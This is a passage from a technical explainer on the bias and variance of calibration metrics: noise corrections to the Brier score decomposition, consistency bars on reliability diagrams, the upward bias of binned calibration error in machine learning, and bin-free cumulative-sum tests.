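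The floor depends on the number of groups and the number of forecasts, but not on how the forecasts are spread over the groups. This makes it risky to compare forecasting systems that use different numbers of distinct probabilities. An ensemble forecast runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs in which the event happens can serve as its probability. Ten runs allow 11 different probabilities, and 50 runs allow 51. If both systems were perfectly calibrated and used every available probability over 500 forecasts, the reliability term would average 0.0033 for the smaller ensemble and 0.0167 for the larger, which would make the larger one look five times worse.

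If no two scores are equal and every forecast has its own group, f is that forecast's outcome. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the reliability term then equals the Brier score and the resolution equals the uncertainty, so the split is useless. Grouping nearby scores avoids this, but Murphy's formula is then exact only for forecasts rounded to their group's average. This rounding can raise or lower the Brier score.

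### Subtracting the noise

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed a correction that does not assume perfect calibration. It estimates the noise in each group from the outcomes. The quantity f(1 − f) averages slightly less than c(1 − c), by a factor of (m − 1)/m, so f(1 − f)/(m − 1) averages exactly c(1 − c)/m. The corrected squared gap is

(f − s)² − f(1 − f)/(m − 1)

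In the group with a score of 0.15, five of the 20 events happened. The squared gap is 0.0100, and subtracting the correction of 0.1875/19 = 0.0099 leaves about 0.0001.

The other two terms are biased as well. Noise spreads the observed frequencies apart, which usually makes resolution look too high. But a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100%, and is always right, has no noise within groups. The estimated resolution is then slightly too low, because the overall frequency F is itself an estimate. For the same reason the uncertainty term is too low on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. Ferro and Fricker's corrections leave the Brier score unchanged. For the 200 forecasts they give, apart from rounding:

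| Term | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | 0.0085 | −0.0020 |
| Resolution | 0.0500 | 0.0407 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2500 | 0.2513 |
| Brier score | 0.2085 | 0.2085 |

An unbiased estimate of a squared error can be negative. If the true error is zero, the estimates must average zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. The corrected squared gap equals the average of (y₁ − s)(y₂ − s) over all pairs of different cases in the group. The errors in a pair are independent, so their product averages (c − s)², but a single product can be negative. With two forecasts of 50% and one event, the corrected squared gap is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. For a perfect forecaster with ten groups of reasonable size, the corrected reliability term is negative slightly more than half the time. Replacing negative values with zero would make the estimate too high on average again.

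A negative estimate isn't proof of good calibration either. Spiegelhalter's test rejected perfect calibration on these same 200 outcomes.

Ferro and Fricker also proved that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. One obstacle is that a group may contain only one forecast. An estimate from a single outcome takes one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its average is a linear function of the event's probability c and can't equal the variance c(1 − c) for every c. The correction also fails in such a group because it divides by m − 1, which is 0.

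The bias matters most when a forecaster wants to know how much recalibration would help. Bröcker found in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) that the uncorrected terms give too optimistic an estimate of the best score that recalibration could reach. In the example above, that score is uncertainty minus resolution, or 0.2000 before the correction and 0.2105 after it. The corrected figure is worse than the actual score of 0.2085, so there is no sign that replacing each forecast with its group's observed frequency would help on new forecasts. With 10 groups and 500 forecasts, the uncorrected estimate of the best possible score is about 0.004 too low. A forecaster who recalibrated with the observed frequencies would also do about 0.004 worse than the best possible score, because those frequencies are noisy.

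Bröcker also studied the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi, 2026), a paper on forensic DNA evidence, uses Bröcker's approximations for the bias in this score's reliability and resolution terms. With K groups and n forecasts, the bias is about K/(2n) for reliability and (K − 1)/(2n) for resolution. For example, 10 groups and 500 forecasts give a reliability floor of 0.01 in natural-logarithm units. Unlike the floor for the Brier score, it doesn't depend on the scores, provided each group contains enough events and non-events.

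### How much the terms vary

Subtracting the average noise does not remove the variation from one sample to the next. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 10 groups, 500 forecasts and s(1 − s) equal to 0.2, the reliability term has a standard deviation of about √(2 × 10 × 0.2²)/500 = 0.0018. An uncorrected value of 0.006 is therefore only about one standard deviation above the 0.004 expected from noise alone.

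In 2014 Siegert derived approximate variances for all three terms, with and without the bias correction. The terms depend on a few totals, such as the number of forecasts and events in each group. Siegert's method calculates how much a small change in each total would change each term, then combines these rates of change with the totals' variances and covariances to give an error bar without simulation. The approximation is least trustworthy when the calibration error is close to zero, because the error is squared and a straight line approximates a square poorly where its slope is zero. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also perform poorly there.

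The bias correction increases the variance. When every score in a group of m forecasts is 50%, it multiplies the standard deviation of the squared gap by m/(m − 1), raising it by about 5% with 20 forecasts and doubling it with two. In very small groups, the corrected figure may be right on average but too erratic to be much use for a single set of forecasts.

### Consistency resampling

Bröcker and Smith, who published their consistency bars between Murphy's work and these corrections, left the observed frequencies alone and drew the noise on the diagram instead. Their method simulates what the diagram would look like if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. For n forecasts it works as follows:

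1. Draw n scores at random from the forecaster's own scores, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn score s, generate an artificial outcome that is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise.
3. Group the artificial cases as in the original diagram and calculate the frequency of ones in each group.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
5. In each group, mark the range that contains the middle 90% or 95% of the artificial frequencies.

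The real outcomes play no part in the simulation. Only the comparison at the end uses them.

Drawing the scores afresh accounts for how the number of forecasts in each group would vary from season to season. If a group has 20 of the 200 forecasts, the resampled group usually has between 12 and 28. If we instead hold the scores fixed, and all the scores in a group are equal, we don't need to simulate, because the number of events follows a binomial distribution and we can read the range from it directly. At a score of 0.15 with 20 forecasts, the middle 95% runs from 0 to 6 events, or 0% to 30%. At a score of 0.05, it runs from 0 to 3 events, or 0% to 15%.

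The range at a score of 0.05 extends 5 percentage points below the score and 10 above it. This asymmetry is one reason to draw the bars on the diagonal, where a perfect forecaster's frequencies would be centred. Suppose three of the 20 events happen, giving an observed frequency of 15%, which is just inside the bar. The same bar moved to the observed point would run from 10% to 25% and exclude the score of 0.05, wrongly suggesting miscalibration.

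Bars around the observed frequency are approximate confidence intervals for the true frequency, and they require a different simulation. The usual one resamples score-outcome pairs and recalculates the diagram. Tygert draws 20 such diagrams in light gray to show the uncertainty in the observed curve. At a score of 0.15 with five events in 20, and the group size held fixed, resampling pairs gives a 95% range of 10% to 45%, compared with 0% to 30% for the consistency bar.

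Resampling pairs can fail badly in a group where none of the events happened. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20 events a score of 0.05, none of them will happen about 36% of the time. Every resampled outcome in that group is then a 0, so the resampling bar has no width and seems to show that the true frequency is exactly zero. The consistency bar for the same group still runs from 0% to 15%.

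R-universe's manual *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression* describes an R package that now lets users choose whether to draw the shaded region around the diagonal or around the estimate.

### Forecasts on neighbouring days

Step 2 draws every outcome independently. Lai and colleagues object that weather forecasts clearly violate the independence assumption behind the usual intervals on reliability diagrams, and cite a concern in the meteorology literature that these intervals may be too narrow. The martingale argument of 1993 resolves this objection only if a forecaster knows each outcome before giving the next forecast. Someone who forecasts five days ahead each day makes four more forecasts before the first outcome is known, and one unexpected weather system can make several of these forecasts wrong in the same direction.

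Pinson and co-authors (2009) extended consistency bars to forecasts with serial correlation, and found that the new bars came closer to the intended coverage than bars made by independent resampling. For confidence bands around the observed curve, the usual way to account for serial correlation is to resample blocks of consecutive days. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) did this 1,000 times for next-day weather forecasts, joining the end of the record to the beginning so that a block could start on any day. All the forecasting systems it compared gave probabilities that were too high across most of the scale.

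### Reading several bars at once

Each bar on a reliability diagram is a separate test. *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (2020) interprets its 95% bars this way, rejecting perfect reliability when a point falls outside its bar. With ten independent groups and exact 95% bars, a perfect forecaster has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of at least one point outside its bar, and with 20 groups the chance is 64%. One such point is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but three out of ten would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

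Counts of events are whole numbers, so error bars usually can't be exact and tend to be a little too wide. With 20 forecasts at each of the ten scores from 0.05 to 0.95, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, instead of the 40% that exact bars would give.

Raising the confidence level of each bar reduces false alarms. With ten bars at 99.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%. *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019) used 99% bars on artificial forecasts that were reliable by construction, and every point fell inside its bar. With ten groups and exact 99% bars, that should happen about 90% of the time.

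A less conservative method is to widen all the bars together until 95% of the simulated diagrams lie entirely inside them. Most published bars aren't made this way. For example, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) gives an algorithm for consistency bands that takes percentiles separately at each score, so the stated level applies to one point of the curve at a time.

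A reader who checks the bars one by one can also miss a pattern. In the earlier comparison of tests, all three sets of 200 outcomes stay inside their 95% bars at every score, yet at least one test rejected each set. Each gap is small enough to be chance, but together the gaps are too large or too regular for chance. Wider bars would make this problem worse.

### From ten bars to one p-value

Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, applied consistency resampling to neural networks to test a single summary metric, such as the binned calibration error. The first two steps are the same, but the analyst then calculates that metric from each artificial dataset instead of a frequency for each group. The p-value is the share of artificial values at least as large as the real one. Because there is only one comparison, the multiple-comparison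 problem disappears. The test also needs no formula for the metric's noise floor, which is convenient for the absolute gaps that machine-learning researchers prefer to squared ones.

The result still depends on the metric. For the 200 forecasts whose scores are too extreme, the reliability term is 0.0085, close to the floor of 0.0084, so its p-value is about 0.4. Resampling with Spiegelhalter's statistic instead would give a very small p-value for the same data.

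Vaicenavicius and colleagues wanted the p-value partly because researchers were comparing models by their raw calibration errors, although the noise floor can differ between models. Their simplest example has two equally common classes that can always be told apart. One model always gives the right class a probability of 1, and another always gives each class a probability of 0.5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but if we test each on one case, using a single bin, the first has a measured error of 0 and the second an error of 0.5.

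They also tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For LeNet, an early and fairly simple network, they drew bars from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 1,000 resamples, and the diagrams gave no clear reason to reject calibration. The diagrams for two more modern networks, ResNet and DenseNet, were less consistent with calibration, even though these networks could have lower measured errors than LeNet.

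P-values are a poor way to rank models, however. A model can have a small p-value because its error is large, or because its noise floor is low enough to make a small error detectable. In another experiment, the researchers trained LeNet five times on images of handwritten digits and tracked the p-value during training. The test quite consistently flagged the versions with the best logarithmic scores as miscalibrated. Those versions may still have been the most useful, since the logarithmic score also rewards telling the digits apart.

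## Binned calibration error in machine learning and its upward bias, from 2015

Machine-learning researchers usually sum up calibration in one number, the binned calibration error, or ECE. It resembles Murphy's reliability term but averages absolute gaps instead of squared ones. For n cases, where bin b holds n_b cases with mean score s_b and observed frequency f_b,

ECE = Σ(n_b/n)|f_b − s_b|

An ECE of 0.03 means that scores and frequencies differ by 3 percentage points on average, which is easier to interpret than a squared error of 0.0009. But noise is harder to remove from an absolute gap than from a squared one.

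*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) introduced the name *expected calibration error* alongside a new method for recalibrating classifiers. The measure spread after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used it as the main metric. Guo and colleagues tested classifiers that chose among many classes, so they took the probability of the top class as the score and counted the outcome as 1 if that class was correct. On a set of small photographs, LeNet was well calibrated, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but badly overconfident. They also found that *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number fitted on held-out data, removed most of the miscalibration on most datasets.

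Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and others adopted the same method. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, call it the most popular way to measure calibration error. In biology, *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* applies it to models that predict where a DNA sequence came from. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* also uses 15 bins, but with equal numbers of cases in each, and adds Cox's intercept and slope because ECE depends on the binning. Most papers report the ECE without a confidence interval.

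On a real test set, even a perfectly calibrated classifier almost never has an ECE of 0. Guo and colleagues write that ECE equals 0 for such classifiers, which is true with unlimited data.

### The noise floor

Suppose a bin holds n_b cases with scores close to s, and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The gap between frequency and score averages zero, with standard deviation

σ = √(s(1 − s)/n_b)

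The gap is roughly normal unless the bin is small or s is close to 0 or 1. For a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the absolute value has mean σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The mean of its square is σ², so its variance is σ²(1 − 2/π) and its standard deviation is about 0.60σ.

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 1,000 cases scores near 0.8, then each of 15 equal-sized bins holds about 67 cases, and the standard deviation of a bin's observed frequency is σ = √(0.16/66.7) = 0.049. The average absolute gap in each bin is 0.80 × 0.049 = 0.039, and so is the average ECE. The 15 gaps are independent, so the standard deviation of the ECE is 0.60 × 0.049/√15, or about 0.008. The ECE will exceed 0.052, the threshold for a one-sided test, only about 5% of the time. The two-sided 95% null interval runs from about 0.024 to 0.054. An ECE of 0 would be five standard deviations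 below the average.

For B bins with equal numbers of cases, the noise floor is

0.80 × √(s(1 − s)B/n)

With 15 bins and scores near 0.8, the expected binned calibration error of a perfectly calibrated model is 0.087 for 200 cases, 0.012 for 10,000 and 0.004 for 100,000. Reducing this floor tenfold takes a hundred times as many cases. Doubling the number of bins raises it as much as halving the number of cases.

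The standard deviation is 0.60 × √(s(1 − s)/n), which does not depend on the number of bins. With 1,000 cases and 100 bins, the floor rises to about 0.10 but the standard deviation is still 0.008. An error bar based on that standard deviation would make the estimate look precise, even though the estimate is entirely noise.

If the scores vary, the floor is 0.80 × Σ√(n_b s_b(1 − s_b))/n. Unlike the floor for squared gaps, it depends on how the cases are spread over the bins. Consistency resampling, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues used it, does not need this formula and is safer when some bins hold only a few cases.

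### How the bias shrinks as the true error grows

Now suppose the true frequency in a bin is c and differs from the score by δ = c − s. The observed gap is roughly normal with mean δ and standard deviation σ = √(c(1 − c)/n_b). Its absolute value has a *folded normal* distribution, so called because the negative half of the bell curve folds over onto the positive half. The average is

σ√(2/π) × exp(−δ²/(2σ²)) + δ(1 − 2Φ(−δ/σ))

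where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If δ is 0, the second term vanishes and the first is the noise floor. If δ is several times σ, the first term almost vanishes and the average is close to the true gap. Chance then rarely changes the direction of the gap, so noise that makes it larger in some samples balances noise that makes it smaller in others.

The table gives the average ECE when the true frequency is 0.8 in each of 15 equally filled bins and every score is too high by the same amount.

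| True error | Average ECE, 1,000 cases | Average ECE, 10,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| 0.02 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

With 1,000 cases, the bias is 0.039 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, 0.008 for one who is off by 5 points and 0.001 for one who is off by 10. The bias therefore makes the difference in ECE between better and worse calibrated forecasters look smaller than it is. Improving from a 2-point error to perfect calibration lowers the average ECE by 0.003, which is less than half of ECE's standard deviation.

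ECE is also a weak test for scores that are consistently too high or too low, because it ignores the sign of each gap. If all 1,000 scores are near 0.82 and the true frequency is 0.80, the ECE exceeds its 95% threshold about 20% of the time. A two-sided test of the total number of events detects the same error about 38% of the time.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Binning also pushes the estimate down. With unlimited data, the gap in a bin is the average of c(s) − s over the scores in it. The absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values, so the binned error is never larger than the true error. The two are equal only if the errors in each bin all have the same sign. Splitting a bin can raise the binned error but can't lower it.

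Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove this and give an extreme example in which all the scores lie very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the event is certain for the lower scores and impossible for the higher ones, in proportions that make the bin's frequency match its mean score. The binned error is 0, although every score is wrong by almost 0.5. Anyone who knows the bins could construct such a case, however narrow the bins are.

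They also tested whether binning hid error in a real network. They used VGG16, which correctly classified 64.3% of the photographs in the standard ImageNet collection, and recalibrated it with *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic curve to held-out outcomes. They used 20,000 images to fit the curve, 5,000 to choose the bins and 25,000 to measure the error, here the square root of the average squared gap. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose significantly with more bins. They concluded that the real error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate.

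Noise increases with the number of bins, so a rising error is good evidence of hidden miscalibration only after correcting for noise. Suppose c(1 − c) averages 0.15 in the ImageNet test. The squared noise floor is then 15 × 0.15/25,000 = 0.00009 for 15 bins and 0.0006 for 100. Without any correction, going from 15 to 100 bins would raise a measured error of 0.020 to about 0.030, a large part of a doubling but not all of it, even if the finer bins revealed no new miscalibration. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset on which the network was 93.1% accurate, the results for absolute gaps were inconclusive.

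The upward and downward biases can offset each other. Suppose a forecaster's scores fall into ten neighbouring bands with equal numbers of cases. The true frequency is alternately 5 points above and 5 points below the score from one band to the next, starting above, so the true error is 0.05. The table uses equally filled bins and an outcome variance of 0.16 throughout.

| Bins | ECE with unlimited data | Average ECE, 1,000 cases | Average ECE, 10,000 cases |
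| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.109 | 0.054 |

With five bins, the calibration error cancels out entirely, because each bin contains one band of each kind. With 15 bins, it cancels in the third of the bins that straddle two bands, so any gap in those bins is noise. The average estimate from 15 bins is still almost right with 1,000 cases, because the noise happens to offset the error that cancels. With 10,000 cases, the estimate is worse because there is less noise to offset it. A hundred bins are far too many for 1,000 cases but reasonable for 10,000.

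Picking the best number of bins requires knowing the calibration curve. Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that the best number grows with the sample size and also depends on the distribution of scores and the type of bin.

### Correcting for the noise

For squared gaps, Kumar and colleagues adopted the meteorologists' correction, which subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin. They proved how many fewer cases the corrected estimate needs than the uncorrected one.

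Without the correction, sampling noise in each bin adds about c(1 − c)/n to the weighted total, so B bins add an amount proportional to B/n. With the correction, the remaining errors average zero and partly cancel across bins, so their sum grows only as √B/n. Estimating a squared calibration error E² to within 50% with high probability takes a number of cases proportional to B/E² without the correction and √B/E² with it, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that every bin holds at least 1/(2B) of the population.

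Suppose 10,000 cases are split equally among 100 bins, c(1 − c) is 0.16, and every score is off by 5 percentage points. The true squared error is 0.0025. The uncorrected estimate averages 0.0025 + 100 × 0.16/10,000 = 0.0041. The corrected estimate averages 0.0025, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005.

To test this on real images, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated a network on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated its binned error on another 7,000 as the truth. They then drew smaller samples from the 7,000 and estimated the error from each, 1,000 times for each sample size. With 100 bins per class, the corrected estimates were much closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones. With 10 bins the comparison was less clear, although the correction avoided the very bad estimates.

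The correction can also change which model a user selects. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers looked for a model whose calibration error was below 1.5% with 90% confidence. Using the corrected estimate, they could select a model with 100 output values per class, rather than the 15-value model they would have selected using the uncorrected estimate, which had a 13% higher mean squared error.

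These results concern models that output a limited number of values. If the scores are continuous, subtracting the noise gives a better estimate of the binned error, which may still be well below the true error. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed changing the model by fitting a smooth recalibration curve, sorting its outputs into equally filled bins and replacing each output with the average in its bin. The final model has only one possible score per bin, so binning no longer averages together errors at different scores. With 1,000 images for recalibration and 100 bins per class, its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 35% lower than that of *histogram binning*, which replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. Averaging the fitted outputs is less noisy because they vary much less within a bin than the 0-or-1 outcomes do.

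The paper gives only a heuristic for absolute gaps. It treats the observed frequency in each bin as the truth, simulates new frequencies around it from a normal distribution, measures how much the average absolute gap rises, and subtracts that rise from the original ECE. In the paper's experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, this brought the estimates much closer to the ECE of the full test set.

The heuristic removes less than half of the bias for a perfect forecaster. The observed gap already contains noise with variance σ², and the simulation adds more noise with the same variance. The average absolute gap therefore rises by 0.33σ, from 0.80σ to 0.80 × √2 × σ. Subtracting this rise from the original 0.80σ leaves 0.47σ. In the example with 1,000 cases and 15 bins, the average falls from 0.039 to 0.023 when it should fall to zero.

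Subtracting the whole noise floor from the ECE would be right for a perfectly calibrated forecaster but too much for a miscalibrated one. If the true frequency is 0.80 and the scores are near 0.85, the ECE averages 0.058 and the floor calculated from the scores is 0.035. Subtracting the floor leaves 0.023, less than half the true error of 0.05.

### Why no estimate of the absolute error is unbiased

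No correction can remove this bias completely, because no estimator of the absolute calibration error is unbiased. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove this in *V-ECE*, using a result about coin flips that Halmos published in 1946.

They consider the simplest forecaster, who gives every event a probability of 1/2. The data are n independent outcomes, each equal to 1 (the event happens) with probability θ, so the true calibration error is |θ − 1/2|.

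An estimator, with or without bins, assigns a number to every possible sequence of n outcomes. A sequence with k ones has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is a polynomial in θ of degree n. The estimator's average is the sum of its values multiplied by these probabilities, so it is also a polynomial in θ, of degree at most n. If the estimator also uses random numbers, the same argument applies after replacing its value for each sequence with the average over those random numbers.

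An unbiased estimator's average would have to equal |θ − 1/2| for every θ between 0 and 1. The average of any estimator computed from n yes-or-no outcomes is a polynomial in θ, but |θ − 1/2| is not a polynomial, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at θ = 1/2. So no estimator is unbiased, however large n is.

The squared error, (θ − 1/2)² = θ² − θ + 1/4, is a polynomial of degree 2, so two outcomes are enough to estimate it without bias. The meteorologists' correction averages these two-outcome estimates over all pairs in a bin. Taking the square root of the result to convert it to percentage points introduces bias again, because the average of a square root differs from the square root of the average.

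The theorem doesn't establish how large the bias must be. An estimator can have a small bias at every value of θ, or no bias at some values and a noticeable one at others. The corner is at perfect calibration, where the ordinary ECE also has its largest bias.

### Simulations with realistic scores

Real networks don't spread their scores evenly over the bins, so Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias with realistic score distributions. Using the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three datasets, they fitted a smooth distribution to the scores and a smooth calibration curve to the outcomes. The true error of each fitted model can be calculated, so they generated artificial test sets from the model and compared the average estimate with the true value. They defined calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap, so their values are not directly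 comparable with the absolute ECE.

The most extreme case used the scores of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 but generated outcomes as if each score were the true probability. The calibration error was calculated with 15 equal-width bins on each of a million simulated test sets of 200 cases. The measured errors were systematically large, even though the model was perfectly calibrated by construction.

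The formula for squared gaps predicts errors of this kind. If perfectly calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, s(1 − s) averages 1/6, and the square root of the noise floor with 15 bins is √(15/(6n)), which is 11% for 200 cases and 2.2% for 5,000. In the simulations with 5,000 cases, a perfect model could still appear to be off by 2%. With 200 cases, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed.

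They also calculated how often such a metric would miss a real error, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, the metric could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Some researchers calculate calibration error on small batches of examples during training to improve the model. Roelofs and colleagues warn that this may be a mistake with batches of fewer than about 1,000 examples. For 128 cases with scores near 0.8, the floor of the absolute ECE is about 0.11.

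Bins with equal numbers of cases had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried. The difference was largest for the CIFAR models, whose scores are mostly close to 1. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives 190 of 200 cases scores near 0.99, and the other ten scores fall in ten different equal-width bins, with s(1 − s) averaging 0.2. Each of those ten bins contains only one case but adds an average of 0.2/200 to the squared calibration error. The square root of the expected total is 0.10. With 15 equally filled bins, the ten unusual scores share a bin, and the square root falls to 0.04.

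The type of bin matters less for absolute gaps. For the same 200 cases, the floor of the absolute ECE is about 0.026 with equal-width bins and 0.022 with equally filled bins. This may be why *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022), a study of question-answering models, found little difference between the two types and kept the more common equal-width bins.

Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the number of bins, the *monotonic sweep*. It assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. The procedure is:

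1. Divide the cases into two equally filled bins and check that the observed frequency in the higher bin is at least as large as in the lower one.
2. Repeat with three bins, four bins and so on, checking each time that the frequencies never fall from one bin to the next.
3. Stop at the first number of bins that fails the check, and calculate the calibration error with the last number that passed.

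If the assumption is right, only noise can make the observed frequency fall from one bin to the next. The sweep therefore tends to use fewer bins when data are scarce and more when they are plentiful. With the fitted calibration curves, the sweep's average absolute bias was about 30% smaller than that of the meteorologists' correction with equally filled bins.

The correction did better for perfectly calibrated models. The best number of bins for such a model is very small, four or fewer in one of the simulations, because there is no error to detect and each extra bin adds noise. The sweep usually chose more bins than this. The better method therefore depends on how miscalibrated the model is, which is what the user is trying to measure. The comparison may also favor the sweep, because all the fitted curves rise steadily, as the sweep assumes.

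### Which recalibration method looks best

Researchers often use ECE to choose between recalibration methods, but its upward bias can change which method appears best because the size of the bias differs between methods. Suppose two methods both produce perfectly calibrated scores for the same 1,000 cases, and events happen 80% of the time overall. The first gives the cases different scores, all near 0.8, that are spread evenly across 15 bins. The second gives every case a score of 0.8, so they all fall in one bin. The average ECE is 0.039 for the first method and 0.010 for the second. The second therefore appears about four times better calibrated, even though it differs from the first only in discarding information about the cases.

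Roelofs and colleagues checked this on their ten image classifiers, choosing among three methods: histogram binning, temperature scaling and *isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never falls. They estimated the best method for each classifier from smooth fitted curves. They chose that same method for three of the ten classifiers when they used the standard 15-bin error, and for seven when they used the monotonic sweep.

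The comparison covers only ten classifiers, and the "best" method for each was itself estimated from the same kind of steadily rising curve. The sweep picked that method wherever the standard measure did, and for four more classifiers. If the two measures were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same measure one time in eight. The classifiers also share datasets, so they are not independent evidence. The result shows that the choice of measure can change the ranking, but it is weaker evidence that the sweep is generally better.

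Roelofs and colleagues suggest that bias may have affected the conclusions of Guo and colleagues. This is plausible for comparisons between recalibration methods with similar errors, but the main finding, that large networks were overconfident, still holds. Before recalibration, the four CIFAR-100 networks in the 2022 study had measured errors of 17% to 23%. With 10,000 test images and 15 bins, noise alone would produce an error of at most about 2%.

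The newest comparison, by Berta and colleagues, has less discouraging results for simple binning. They took 176 real two-class classifiers, fitted a calibration curve to each, and drew new outcomes from the curves so that the true errors were known. The median absolute error was only 0.012 and the test sets had 947 to 9,632 cases, so noise was often as large as the error. Most of the estimators that fit a curve and measure its distance from the diagonal on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets.

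Yet the ordinary ECE with 15 equally filled bins estimated the absolute error about as accurately as V-ECE, the paper's proposed estimator, which avoids this upward bias. Estimators that reuse the same data also ranked the eight models for each dataset by absolute error better. An upward bias affects a ranking little if it is similar for all the models, as it may be when they predict the same cases and have similar scores.

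## Cumulative sums instead of bins, from 2020

Every binned estimate depends on where the analyst draws the bins. In 2020 Tygert proposed a method that doesn't use bins. It sorts the cases by score and keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and score. Noise from neighbouring cases partly cancels in the total, so the analyst doesn't have to choose how many cases to average over.

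For n cases sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the running sum after the first k cases is

C_k = (1/n) Σ(y − s)

and C₀ = 0. Multiplied by n, it is the number of events among the k lowest-scored cases minus the number the forecaster expected. The plot shows C_k against k/n.

Between any two points on the graph, the height changes by the sum of the gaps in that stretch divided by n, and the horizontal distance is the number of cases divided by n. The slope is therefore the average gap, or the observed frequency minus the mean score. If the graph falls by 0.02 between the 400th and the 600th of 1,000 cases, the slope is −0.02/0.2 = −0.1, so events in that stretch happened 10 percentage points less often than the forecaster predicted. A well-calibrated forecaster's graph stays nearly flat. The height at a single point is a poor guide to calibration at that score, because it includes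 the gaps from all lower scores.

Chance alone can make the graph drift for a while in a way that looks like miscalibration, so Tygert advises readers to trust only long, steep stretches. A triangle at the origin of each plot shows the scale of the noise. In the 2020 paper, the triangle rises above the axis by one standard deviation of the graph's final height. Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, uses two standard deviations, so the triangles in the two papers aren't comparable.

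### Two metrics

The plot gives two summary numbers. One is the maximum absolute value of C_k, often called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric after a similar statistic for comparing distributions. The other, called the Kuiper metric, is the highest value of C_k minus the lowest, including C₀ = 0.

Suppose four cases have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The gaps are −0.2, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2, so C_k takes the values −0.05, 0.10, −0.05 and 0. The maximum absolute value is 0.10 and the range is 0.15.

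The range is also the largest total gap, in either direction, over any run of consecutive scores. It stays the same if we sort from high to low, whereas the maximum absolute value can change. Lane notes that a "binning-free" calibration error, derived separately, is identical to the maximum absolute value.

### From a random walk to a null interval

Under the null hypothesis of perfect calibration, each gap y − s averages zero and has variance s(1 − s). If the outcomes are independent, C_k is a *random walk*, a running total of independent steps that average zero. The variances of the steps add, so the final height C_n has standard deviation

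σ = √(Σ s(1 − s)) / n

Dividing the whole path by σ gives its endpoint a variance of 1. When there are many cases and none contributes much of the total variance, the path behaves like *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path that starts at zero. Changes in Brownian motion over separate stretches of time are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the stretch. Time here is the share of the total variance accumulated so far, so it runs from 0 to 1.

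The maximum absolute value divided by σ therefore approaches the maximum absolute value of Brownian motion, which averages √(π/2), or about 1.25. The range divided by σ approaches the range of Brownian motion, which averages 2√(2/π), or about 1.60. Multiplying these averages by σ gives the noise floors of the two metrics.

Tygert (2023), in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, collects the formulas that turn the metrics into p-values. The probability that the maximum absolute value of Brownian motion is below x is

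(4/π) Σ (−1)^(k−1)/(2k − 1) × exp(−(2k − 1)²π²/(8x²))

and the probability that its range is below x is

Σ (8/x² + 8/((2k − 1)²π²)) × exp(−(2k − 1)²π²/(2x²))

with both sums over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The p-value is 1 minus the result. A few terms are enough. At x = 2.24, the first series gives 0.9957 − 0.0464 + 0.0005 = 0.9498, and at x = 2.50 the second gives 0.9492 + 0.0011 = 0.9503. The 95% thresholds are therefore about 2.24σ for the maximum absolute value and 2.50σ for the range.

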